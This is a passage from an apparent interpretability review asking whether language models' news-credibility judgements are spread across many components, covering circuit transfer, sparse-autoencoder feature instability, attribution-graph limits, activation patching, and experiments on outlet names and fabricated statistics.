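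The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. A circuit for three people might contain everything needed for two people plus some additional parts, which would be one mechanism with an extension. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. In the induction task, which is continuing a repeated sequence, the circuits transferred every time. There were only three variants, but this suggests that at least one well-defined task has a stable circuit even when the prompts change.

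The position of a piece of information can also change which circuit the model uses. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the entity-binding circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Since cues in news articles have no fixed position, the model could use several mechanisms across a set of articles even if it relied on only one cue.

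Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they record which connections have high scores, then cluster prompts with similar records. When they mixed indirect object identification with repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, clustering produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

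Researchers could sort news articles in the same way and might find a shorter list of contributors for each group. But the method worked reliably only where the mechanisms differed most. For variants of one task, the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to find, and nobody knows in advance how many ways a model judges an article.

### Indirect object identification on natural text

Rai and colleagues' variants are still constructed prompts, so we can only infer what would happen on natural text. In a novel, Mary and John would each appear many times, often as "she" and "he". Discarding the repeated name would no longer give the answer, and the model would need other cues, such as who is in the room, who spoke last and who asked for a drink.

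The measurements would also become harder to interpret. After "gave a drink to", the most likely next word might be "the" or "his", so the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" would measure a choice that matters little to the prediction. The subject might also appear 30 times, so researchers could no longer line up the passages word by word.

The heads that copy names would probably still appear in the results, because the model has to copy a name whenever it predicts one from earlier in the text. But the results would also include components that track pronouns, scenes and plausibility. This supports the view that templates make well-defined tasks look more localized than they are, as do results on sentiment. Sentiment has a nine-head circuit in a template, but patching the sentiment direction reverses only about half of the answers on natural reviews.

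But the example from the novel also reveals a weakness in the argument about data. Natural text not only adds noise to indirect object identification but also turns it into a holistic judgement, because the model must weigh several cues. Conversely, if researchers wrote credibility prompts that differed only in the name of the outlet, they might well find a small circuit. That circuit would show how the model uses an outlet's reputation, but not how it weighs reputation against everything else in the article.

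### Features that are too narrow

The problems with dictionaries are easier to separate from the task itself. One is feature splitting, in which a dictionary has several narrow features where researchers expected a single general one. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "during". They found features that were active on some of the prompts, but none that was active on all 12. Features also tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries.

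Splitting can also increase the number of contributors on a single prompt. In the acronym example, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three promoted the same later features, because only the first letter mattered. If they contributed equally, the effective number of contributors would be 3, even though they played the same role on this prompt.

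Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping related features by hand. They tried automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand is manageable for an acronym. For credibility, someone would have to decide whether the features for court filings and government reports are two contributors or one contributor for official documents, and the count would depend on many such decisions.

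Another problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" if the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

A feature for reputable outlets might be inactive on Reuters articles because the dictionary has a separate Reuters feature. Ablating the general feature would then not change how the model judges those articles, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use reputation to judge them.

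### Features that depend on the random seed

The features in a dictionary also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that represents it in the reconstruction.

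The dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE was more consistent than the newer type they used for most of their tests.

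Some features that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of accuracy. Its counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. So failing to find a credibility feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent credibility, because another run might have produced such a feature.

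The effect on a model's predictions may be smaller than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. (This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.) Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none.

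Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstructed activations and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still worsened the predictions far more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

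This weakens the argument from random seeds, because features for word fragments are unlikely to matter to a credibility judgement. But the experiment measured predictions on general text, where credibility may rarely affect the next word, so it doesn't show whether stable features would also account for most of a credibility judgement.

### Features for the word "credibility"

A feature may not represent what its label describes. The website Neuronpedia publishes SAE features for GPT-2 small with machine-written labels. One is labelled as responding to credible statements and claims supported by evidence, which sounds like a judgement. However, this SAE was trained on the residual stream before the first layer, where the vector contains only the token and its position, so the model can't yet have assessed whether evidence supports a claim.

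This feature most strongly promotes the token " cred", with a score of 4.22, while the next highest, " plaus", scores 1.26. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to calculate logits, so the feature probably responds to the token " cred" itself.

Neuronpedia labels another feature, from the middle of the model, as references to the concept of credibility. By that point in the model, attention heads have brought in information from earlier words, so this feature could in principle represent a judgement. But the tokens it promotes most include "ibly" and "ibility", which complete the words "credibly" and "credibility", and it also promotes "legitimacy" and "credentials". These tokens suggest that it responds at least partly to credibility as a topic. If so, it might be active on an essay about unreliable witnesses but inactive on a well-sourced report that never mentions reliability.

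Researchers could test such a feature on well-sourced reports that avoid words related to credibility and on fabricated stories that repeatedly claim to be credible. A feature for the topic of credibility should be more active on the fabricated stories, while a feature for the judgement should be more active on the well-sourced reports, provided that the model judges them more credible.

A dictionary might also lack a credibility feature because of how researchers train it. An SAE learns to use only a few features at a time. If a model keeps a running estimate of credibility, that estimate might have some value at almost every token, so a feature for it would be active most of the time. Training might then favour narrower features that are active less often.

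Dictionaries can contain features for verdicts, though. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These combine inputs from many features for particular kinds of harmful content. They think the model formed this general concept during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes its responses to users. Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and representing the verdict that a request is harmful would help it do so. Most models probably get less direct training in judging whether news articles are credible.

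### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs use dictionary features as their units, so they have the same problems and others. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can fail to explain even induction. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

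The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct option but didn't show how the model had picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some of their graphs "essentially useless". Their method dates from March 2025, and by November *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cited newer attempts to include attention.

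Graphs also contain error nodes, because transcoders don't perfectly reproduce the output of the MLP layers. These nodes represent the missing part of the output. They influence later features but have no inputs and no interpretation. The reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent for the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 30 million features, and about 11.5 per cent for an 18-layer research model. When the researchers ran this smaller model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers and didn't correct for errors, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident, so the test was harder than one on ordinary text.

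Errors can hide the part of the computation researchers want to see. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the words of the request were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it. With the default settings, they typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The size of the final graph depends on where they stop. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. (The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.)

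This kind of pruning keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output, so it is less likely than a fixed threshold to hide a diffuse judgement. If 200 features contributed equally to a verdict, about 160 of them would remain, and the graph would be too large for anyone to understand.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate includes all kinds of prompts, so it doesn't show that graphs fail more often for judgements, though there are several reasons to expect that they would.

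### Why these limits matter more for judgements

A judgement about an article depends on cues scattered through the text, which attention heads must combine. A cue's weight depends partly on how strongly a head attends to the words that contain it. An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can show that a named source contributed to the judgement but not why the model attended more strongly to that source than to an implausible figure in the next sentence. Researchers studying a judgement mainly want to know how the model weighs such cues.

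Experiments that change features to check a graph don't fill this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed in them. If suppressing a feature for sensational language would normally make the model attend more to the article's sources, these experiments would miss that effect.

Graphs also show only active features, while a judgement may depend on what is missing. An article might seem less credible because it has no named sources, no date and no response from the people it accuses. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it can answer a question. Features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer, so researchers must look at inactive features to understand the response. Ameisen and colleagues found these by comparing prompts about real and invented people. To do the same for credibility,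 researchers would first have to guess which missing cue mattered.

Longer inputs also produce larger graphs because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, the number of active features grows in proportion to input length. At the average of 235 active features per token in the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, a 12-token sentence has about 2,800 and a 500-token article has about 117,500. The article may not require a more complicated judgement, but researchers have about 40 times as many features to sort through.

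Each graph also covers only one prompt. To learn how a model judges articles in general, researchers would have to compare graphs for many articles. Because of feature splitting, two graphs could contain different features that do the same job, and the mechanism would look less consistent than it is.

Finally, it is harder to check what features mean when the task has no exact answer. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could measure each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled several features when relying on examples of text. One that seemed to represent a sum ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No complete list of credible and dubious articles exists for a similar check, so mistakes in labelling credibility features could easily go unnoticed.

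### Choosing better units

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by working with the model's own neurons instead of trained dictionaries. When Arora and colleagues switched from MLP outputs to neurons, the circuits for subject-verb agreement shrank a hundredfold. The model was the same, so most of the original spread came from how researchers had described it. Removing the about 200 neurons they ended up with eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, so the list was nearly complete.

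Neurons have no reconstruction error and don't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. When no matched pairs of prompts were available, they also worked better than the alternatives. This matters for judgements because researchers often can't write two articles that differ only in credibility. However, the sentences in this test came from templates, so it doesn't show that the method would work on news articles.

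Arora and colleagues also traced how a Llama model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score for the five most likely next words. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activity changed the model's answer.

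The 23 neurons make a readable explanation, but the researchers chose them by hand from a list of 257. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. If a question with a one-word answer involves 257 neurons, researchers shouldn't expect better units of analysis to reduce a credibility judgement to a handful.

### Shorter lists that are still long

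Better tools may therefore shorten the list of contributors but still leave many. Suppose a search finds 20,000 small contributors to a credibility verdict, and a change of units reduces them to 200. The original tools would have been responsible for 99 per cent of the apparent contributors, but the remaining 200 would still be far more than the few heads that pass on the position of a repeated name in the Mary and John example.

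The tools can explain the contrast only if they also inflate the count more for judgements than for crisp tasks. The hundredfold improvement was for a crisp task. If the same change of units also cut the count for credibility by a factor of 100, the ratio between the two counts would stay the same. The arguments about attention, missing cues and length give reasons to think that current tools are worse for judgements, but they don't show how much worse.

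The problems with dictionaries also can't explain results from methods that don't use them. Researchers can ablate or patch whole attention heads and MLP layers without training a dictionary. If they did this for a credibility judgement and found many small effects, they would have to explain them by self-repair, the variety of the articles or the model itself, rather than by feature splitting or random seeds.

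Some evidence also suggests that the model itself is complicated. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer on almost every prompt they investigated, including simple ones. In the Dallas example, one route goes through Texas while another leads directly from Dallas to Austin. They saw these parallel routes in graphs of an imperfect replacement model, but interventions on the original model confirmed the main effects. A judgement that draws on a whole article probably involves at least as many routes as a question about a state capital.

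### Separating spread in the model from spread in the dictionary

To find out whether the spread is in the model or the dictionary, researchers could keep the model and the articles fixed and vary only the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest how to do this. Their unstable features differed from run to run but spanned much the same subspace of activation space each time. In an experiment on artificial data with a known structure, the SAEs likewise recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

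Researchers could train several dictionaries on the same layer of one model, varying the size and random seed. For each dictionary, they would find the features that account for, say, 80 per cent of the difference in the model's verdicts between credible and dubious articles. They would then find the main dimensions along which those features' activity varies across the articles. On new articles, they would remove these dimensions one by one and count how many it took to eliminate 80 per cent of the difference.

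Suppose the model represents credibility as a single variable and the dictionaries split it into several features. A small dictionary might list 10 features and a large one 40, but with either dictionary, removing one or a few dimensions would eliminate most of the difference. If instead the model adds up 200 independent cues of equal strength, each with its own direction, researchers would have to remove about 160 dimensions, whichever dictionary they used. The number would be lower if the cues were correlated, but it should still be large and fairly consistent between dictionaries.

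The dimensions should be ordered by how much the features' activity varies along them, without using the verdict. The weighted sum of 200 cues also corresponds to a single direction, so a method that searched for the direction with the greatest effect on the verdict could remove most of the difference in both cases.

Researchers should repeat the measurement with neurons, which don't depend on a feature dictionary, and within groups of similar articles, in case the model uses different cues for different kinds of text. They should also run it on subject-verb agreement in the same model. If agreement needed as many dimensions as credibility, then credibility would not be unusually spread out, even if its list of features were long.

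## What experiments on credibility show

Several recent experiments measure how models judge credibility, and the three explanations predict different results. Two cues a model might use are the outlet that published an article and the quality of the article's sourcing. If a verdict is the sum of many weak contributions, each cue should have a small effect, and the two effects could pass through separate parts of the model and combine only in the final logits. If a verdict lies along a single direction, the effects should combine earlier, at a shared stage where a better outlet and better sourcing shift the residual stream the same way. If credibility only appears spread out because of the data and tools researchers use, it should become about as easy to locate as the choice between "Mary" and "John" once they compare articles that differ in only one respect.

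### How models rate news sites

Researchers can use a model's answers alone to estimate how much a cue matters. For *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models from 2024 and early 2025 the text of news sites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining reliability. They compared the answers for 2,286 sites with ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses news sites on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. The models recognised 85 to 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did less well on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rated 32 per cent of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent.

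Loru and colleagues also used ratings from another organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models' agreement with these ratings often exceeded 90 per cent for sites of high or low credibility. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about three-quarters of the sites of medium credibility. A weighted sum of cues would produce this pattern, because mixed cues would nearly cancel out and the answer would then depend on the model's general leaning. A single graded cue, such as the outlet's reputation, would also produce it.

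Another result suggests that the models rely heavily on an outlet's reputation. When Loru and colleagues gave the models only a site's web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage as well. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.) GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage. The address was nearly enough by itself, so it is not a weak cue. However, the homepages usually contain the outlet's name too, so this comparison doesn't show how well the models would do with the text and no name. If they did nearly as well, the name and the text would be interchangeable cues, as Brunswik expected cues to be for human judges.

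Yang and Menczer (2025) found in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* that eight models agreed more with one another than with human experts about the credibility of news outlets. The average rank correlation was 0.81 between models and 0.59 between models and experts. A plausible reason is that the models learned similar reputations from similar training text.

Loru and colleagues also asked each model for keywords that explained its ratings. The models gave words such as "conspiracy" and the names of politicians for unreliable sites, and words for neutrality and transparency for reliable ones. The researchers conclude that models may rely on associations between words rather than reasoning about evidence. In another experiment, models and people did the same evaluation step by step. According to Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language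 Models*, the people used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural traces and words associated with reputation or ideology.

But keywords and stated criteria are part of a model's output, and they may not be what produced the verdict. The errors are somewhat better evidence of what did. The models rejected reliable sites more often when the sites leaned right, which suggests that political language, or something correlated with it, makes the models more likely to reject a site. To identify the cue responsible, researchers would have to change one cue and keep the others the same.

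### The same articles under eight mastheads

Liao and Cao tested the effect of the outlet's name. They wrote six articles on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, and showed each one to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 28 layers, under the mastheads of eight outlets. The average Yes-minus-No score ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer, a difference of 10.91. These scores correspond to odds of more than 500 to 1 in favour of "Yes" for the New York Times and nearly 100 to 1 in favour of "No" for the Enquirer.

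Part of this difference comes from the page design, because the four reputable outlets had a broadsheet layout and the other four had a tabloid layout. Without a masthead, however, the scores for the two layouts differed by only 0.99. Among the four outlets with the tabloid layout, the score fell by 6.07 from the Daily Mail to the Enquirer, so the name matters a great deal even when the layout is the same.

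The size of the effect also depends on how the question is worded. Liao and Cao tried five wordings, and the range fell from about 10.9 when they asked whether the source was credible to 3.30 when they asked about trust. The ranking of the outlets also changed, and the correlation between these two versions was only 0.48. The layers and features they found for one question may therefore not be the ones the model uses for a closely related question.

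They then varied the content. Each article had a well-sourced version, with named sources and public records, and a red-flag version, with anonymous sources and sensational language. Both versions reported the same facts at similar length. The table gives the average credibility scores.

| Outlet | Well-sourced version | Red-flag version |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloid | −1.00 | −4.21 |

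Better sourcing adds 3.29 to an article's score in a reputable newspaper and 3.21 in a tabloid, so the effects of outlet and content are almost perfectly additive, as in a weighted sum. The outlet has 1.79 times the weight of the content (95 per cent confidence interval 1.41 to 2.36). As a result, the model gives a badly sourced article in a reputable newspaper a higher score than a well-sourced one in a tabloid.

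When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the score was above +2 for well-sourced versions and about −7 for versions with red flags, whatever the outlet. The model therefore has information about the sourcing, but gives it less weight than the outlet's name when judging credibility.

Other cues had much smaller effects. A famous journalist's byline had 0.06 times the effect of the content, a named expert in the text 0.10 times and the page format 0.28 times. If we treat these as contributions alongside 1.79 for the outlet and 1 for the content, the effective number of contributors is about 2.4. This figure is rough because the numbers come from separate experiments. The content cue also combines several smaller ones, such as hedging and named records, and the weak-cue view could still be true of these, though it is not true of the outlet's name,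 at least in this model.

Liao and Cao tested seven models and found that the outlet's weight relative to content ranged from 0.44 to 3.44. Content mattered more than the outlet in two of the models.

### A probe that read the outlet's name

Researchers can easily find a place in the model that seems to store credibility but does not. Liao and Cao's probe separated reputable outlets from tabloids perfectly even at the first layer, but it did so by detecting the outlets' names.

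The task was too easy because there were only eight names, while the residual stream has 3,584 numbers at each position. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can usually divide eight groups of points in any way the researcher likes. It can learn to put the names Reuters and BBC on one side and the Sun on the other without any information about their reputations. This is also why probes had some success with arbitrary labels.

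Memorised outlet names can't fully explain the result, however, because accuracy also stayed at its ceiling when Liao and Cao tested the probe on an outlet they had left out of its training. Page layout is a likely alternative. Every reputable outlet had the broadsheet page, so a probe that recognised that design would classify a new outlet correctly.

The layout could also explain some of the fit of Liao and Cao's regression probe, which had an R² of 0.79 on new outlets. A probe that recognised only the layout, and predicted each outlet's score as the average score of the other three outlets that shared it, would have an R² of about 0.49 on the eight scores that Liao and Cao report. The regression probe has therefore found more than the layout, but its R² is only about 0.30 higher, and the comparison uses only eight outlets.

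### When the verdict reaches the last token

Liao and Cao's patching runs give stronger evidence. In each run, they copied the entire residual stream at the last token from one page into another. They first used pages whose masthead was changed from the Daily Mail to the National Enquirer, then a set of pages that differed only in outlet and a set that differed only in content quality. The table shows the transfer at each layer.

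| Layer | Daily Mail and Enquirer mastheads | Outlet changed | Content changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | not reported | not reported |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 26 | not reported | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 28 | 1.00 | not reported | not reported |

Liao and Cao conclude from the first column of results that the model forms its credibility judgement at layers 19 to 21. The other columns show it starting at layer 18 or earlier, so the exact layer depends on the pages. In InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, transfer reached 0.48 by 64 per cent of the way through the network, also about layer 18 of 28.

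Transfer averaged 0.76 for the outlet and 0.75 for the content over layers 19 to 21. Liao and Cao infer that the two cues converge on one shared mechanism. They think the outlet prevails because it changes the signal more (10.4 logits, compared with 3.6 for the content), not because it has a privileged route. If they are right, this mechanism is the shared stage that the single-direction view predicts.

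But some of this agreement would appear in any such experiment. The last position's final state determines the next token, so copying that state copies the answer, and transfer must be 1 for every cue and task. A few layers earlier, the result is nearly as certain, because the recipient page can affect the answer only if the remaining attention heads read more information from it. We can therefore learn almost nothing about credibility from the equal values at layers 24 and 26.

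*Look Before You Leap* (2023) demonstrates this with a question-answering task in Pythia-2.8b. Patching before layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged. Patching after layer 27 gave the donor's answer a probability of over 80 per cent, which amounts to hard-coding the donor's output. Patching between these layers was more informative, because the model then answered the donor's question about the recipient's text. At those layers, the last position contained the donor's question but not yet its answer.

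The same transition occurs in other tasks. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) patched reasoning models at a word in their reasoning that changed the final answer. The effect of patching that word faded in the later layers, and at about the same depth, patching the position just before the answer began to affect the answer. A late transition to the last token is therefore normal and isn't evidence of a special mechanism for credibility.

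The transition also does not identify the components that produce it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied how Llama-3.1-8B follows an instruction to answer from a supplied text or from its own knowledge. When the researchers patched the whole residual stream, the instruction seemed to have taken effect by layer 16. Only experiments on the attention components showed that layers 13 to 16 had brought the information in. Patching the whole stream also did not reveal that layer 24 helps suppress an answer.

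Liao and Cao's result therefore shows when the judgement forms more clearly than where its parts are. By layer 21, the last token has received most of what the outlet and the content contribute. The two contributions also arrive at the same pace, with nearly identical transfer even at layers 18 and 19, where the two wouldn't have to match. This is evidence against one version of the idea that they take separate routes, in which information about the outlet arrives well before or after information about the content.

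Copying the whole state from one article to another (a full patch) doesn't rule out two parallel routes. Suppose a better outlet moves the state along direction A, better sourcing moves it along direction B at right angles to A, and later layers add the two movements together. A full patch would transfer both movements in full, even though the cues have nothing in common until those later layers. To test for a shared direction, researchers could find the direction that distinguishes reputable outlets from tabloids, then copy only the position along that direction from a well-sourced article into a red-flag one. The score should rise about as much as with a full patch if the cues share a direction, and hardly change if their directions are separate.

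### Work that a last-token patch can miss

Patching only the last token also misses what happens at other positions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), researchers asked a Llama model to count forward from a given weekday, and patched the day and the number of days separately, both at their own positions and at the last token. The number reached the last token at about layer 15 and the day at about layer 18, and the answer appeared there afterwards. The researchers could not have isolated the day by patching the last token alone, because the number had always arrived there first.

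The equivalent experiment for credibility would patch the masthead and the phrases about sources at their own positions, and find the layer after which patching each one no longer changes the model's judgement. This would show at which layer the model moves information from each cue, and whether that information passes through an intermediate position, as sentiment does when it is stored at commas.

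Research on another holistic judgement gives some reason to expect the computation to be spread across many positions. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It exchanged internal states between a base model and its fine-tuned version, rather than between two texts. Below layer 12, no single group of positions accounted for the difference between the versions, and exchanging all positions at once had the clearest effect. In one direction of exchange, the instruction before the text carried 34 to 48 per cent of the difference at layers 6 to 10, about as much as the positions after the text. Patching only the last token would have missed the instruction's contribution at these layers.

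### Single features that move the verdict

Liao and Cao trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 28,672 features on the last token's state at layer 20 to find out what that state contains. One feature was active on pages from the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and another on pages from the Enquirer, the Sun and the Daily Mirror. Adding the tabloid feature to a New York Times page lowered its score by 3.63, and adding the reputable-outlet feature to an Enquirer page raised its score by 1.62. They repeated the training with five random seeds, and each SAE had a feature that correlated strongly with the score (0.81 on average).

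They then searched for features that would explain why the outlet outweighs the content, but the search was inconclusive. They attribute this to credibility being spread across many features at layer 20. They therefore relied on patching and did not build an attribution graph.

One feature can change the score by 3.63 even though credibility is spread over many. Adding a feature shows how far the score moves when researchers strengthen that feature, not how much the normal score depends on it. Suppose that replacing the Enquirer's masthead with that of the New York Times changes 200 features, each of which adds 0.05 to the score, for a total difference of 10. If researchers add one of them at 70 times its usual strength, the score moves by 3.5, even though this feature normally supplies half a per cent of the difference. The amount added also mattered in Liao and Cao's experiment, where a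 quarter of the largest amount lowered the New York Times score by only 0.69.

The search for the outlet's advantage also required features that respond differently to the outlet and the content, so that the balance between them could explain the verdict. If both cues activate the same features, there is no such difference to find, and the failed search would support the idea of a shared stage. But the search could also have failed because the dictionary splits credibility into many narrow features. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ablate the features in groups and check whether the groups that reduce the outlet's effect also reduce the content's effect.

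Patching avoids the problem because it copies every feature at once. That also means it gives no indication of how many features matter.

### Fabricated statistics in a group conversation

A masthead is a cue that a model can look up, in effect, from what it learned in training. Other cues take some work to evaluate. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice when a source's statistics are impossible. They showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains, and asked for an estimate. One source, an analyst, presented a claim in several ways. The influence of the analyst was

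influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the analyst says 49 per cent, the others average 82 and the model answers 65.5, the influence is 0.5.

A reader could check that the analyst's statistics were impossible or implausible. In the retention scenario, the analyst surveyed 2,400 accounts and reported a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent. A sample of that size should give an interval of about 73.3 to 76.7 per cent, which is more than 50 times as wide. The analyst also reported a p-value smaller than the study design could produce in a scenario about advertising, and an implausibly high correlation of 0.97 in one about public health.

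When the analyst was the only source to disagree, impossible statistics had nearly the same effect as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley compare both with a version that described the same method but gave no statistics. The increase in the analyst's influence from adding impossible statistics was about 74 per cent of the increase from adding valid ones. Total influence was even more similar, averaging 0.51 with impossible statistics and 0.56 with valid ones across the six models.

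Models would give the same result if they merely shifted their estimates towards a precise-looking number. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 36 per cent for an analyst who gave no method or statistics. Jargon that didn't suit the task had much less effect.

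The same models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the claim by itself. They also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. All six models identified the impossible interval in at least 95 per cent of reviews. Most identified the excessive correlation, but none identified the p-value problem in more than 23 per cent of reviews. The models may therefore be unable to do the check in the advertising scenario.

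The scenarios behind the 74 per cent average also differ. Pradhan and Goley report each source's share of the total influence, averaged over all patterns of agreement. In the retention scenario, the analyst's share in Claude Opus 4.5 was 60 per cent with no statistics, 72 per cent with valid ones and 60 per cent with impossible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 likewise gave the impossible interval little or no credit, so the general claim that models don't verify statistics is too strong. In the public health scenario, however, the analyst's share in Opus was 75 per cent with a valid correlation and 84 per cent with an impossible one. Opus had identified that flaw in 96 per cent of its reviews, which makes this the clearest case of a model failing to use a check that it can perform.

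### What the prompting tests show

The reviewers were asked to look for statistical problems, while the models reading the thread were asked to produce an estimate. Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the thread. A general request to evaluate the sources critically changed little. A request to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the analyst's influence in some models, but usually even when the statistics were valid. The most specific instruction was a checklist of the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. The table shows the analyst's influence with no added instruction and with the checklist.

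| Model | Impossible statistics, no instruction | Valid statistics, no instruction | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
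| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because it did not reduce the influence of impossible statistics in any model without also reducing that of valid ones. That standard is demanding, and the checklist did improve discrimination, though it remained far from perfect. The gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. In GPT-5.4, influence fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. However, an operator would need to know the type of error already to write such a checklist.

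The cues that researchers need to locate can therefore change with the prompt. For example, a map of how a model weighs sources might need to include numerical consistency when the prompt contains a checklist, but not when the instruction is neutral.

### Style transfers between subjects and validity doesn't

Pradhan and Goley then looked for these cues inside Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, which both have 64 layers. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt and tested each probe on a scenario it had not been trained on. This guards well against the mistake of the name-reading probe, because a probe that has memorised the vocabulary of customer retention should fail on scenarios about wastewater or disease.

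One probe distinguished sound methods from unsuitable jargon. At layer 8, its average AUC on new scenarios was 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The result held after controlling for text length and the density of technical terms. Both models therefore have a direction for methodological style that applies across subjects.

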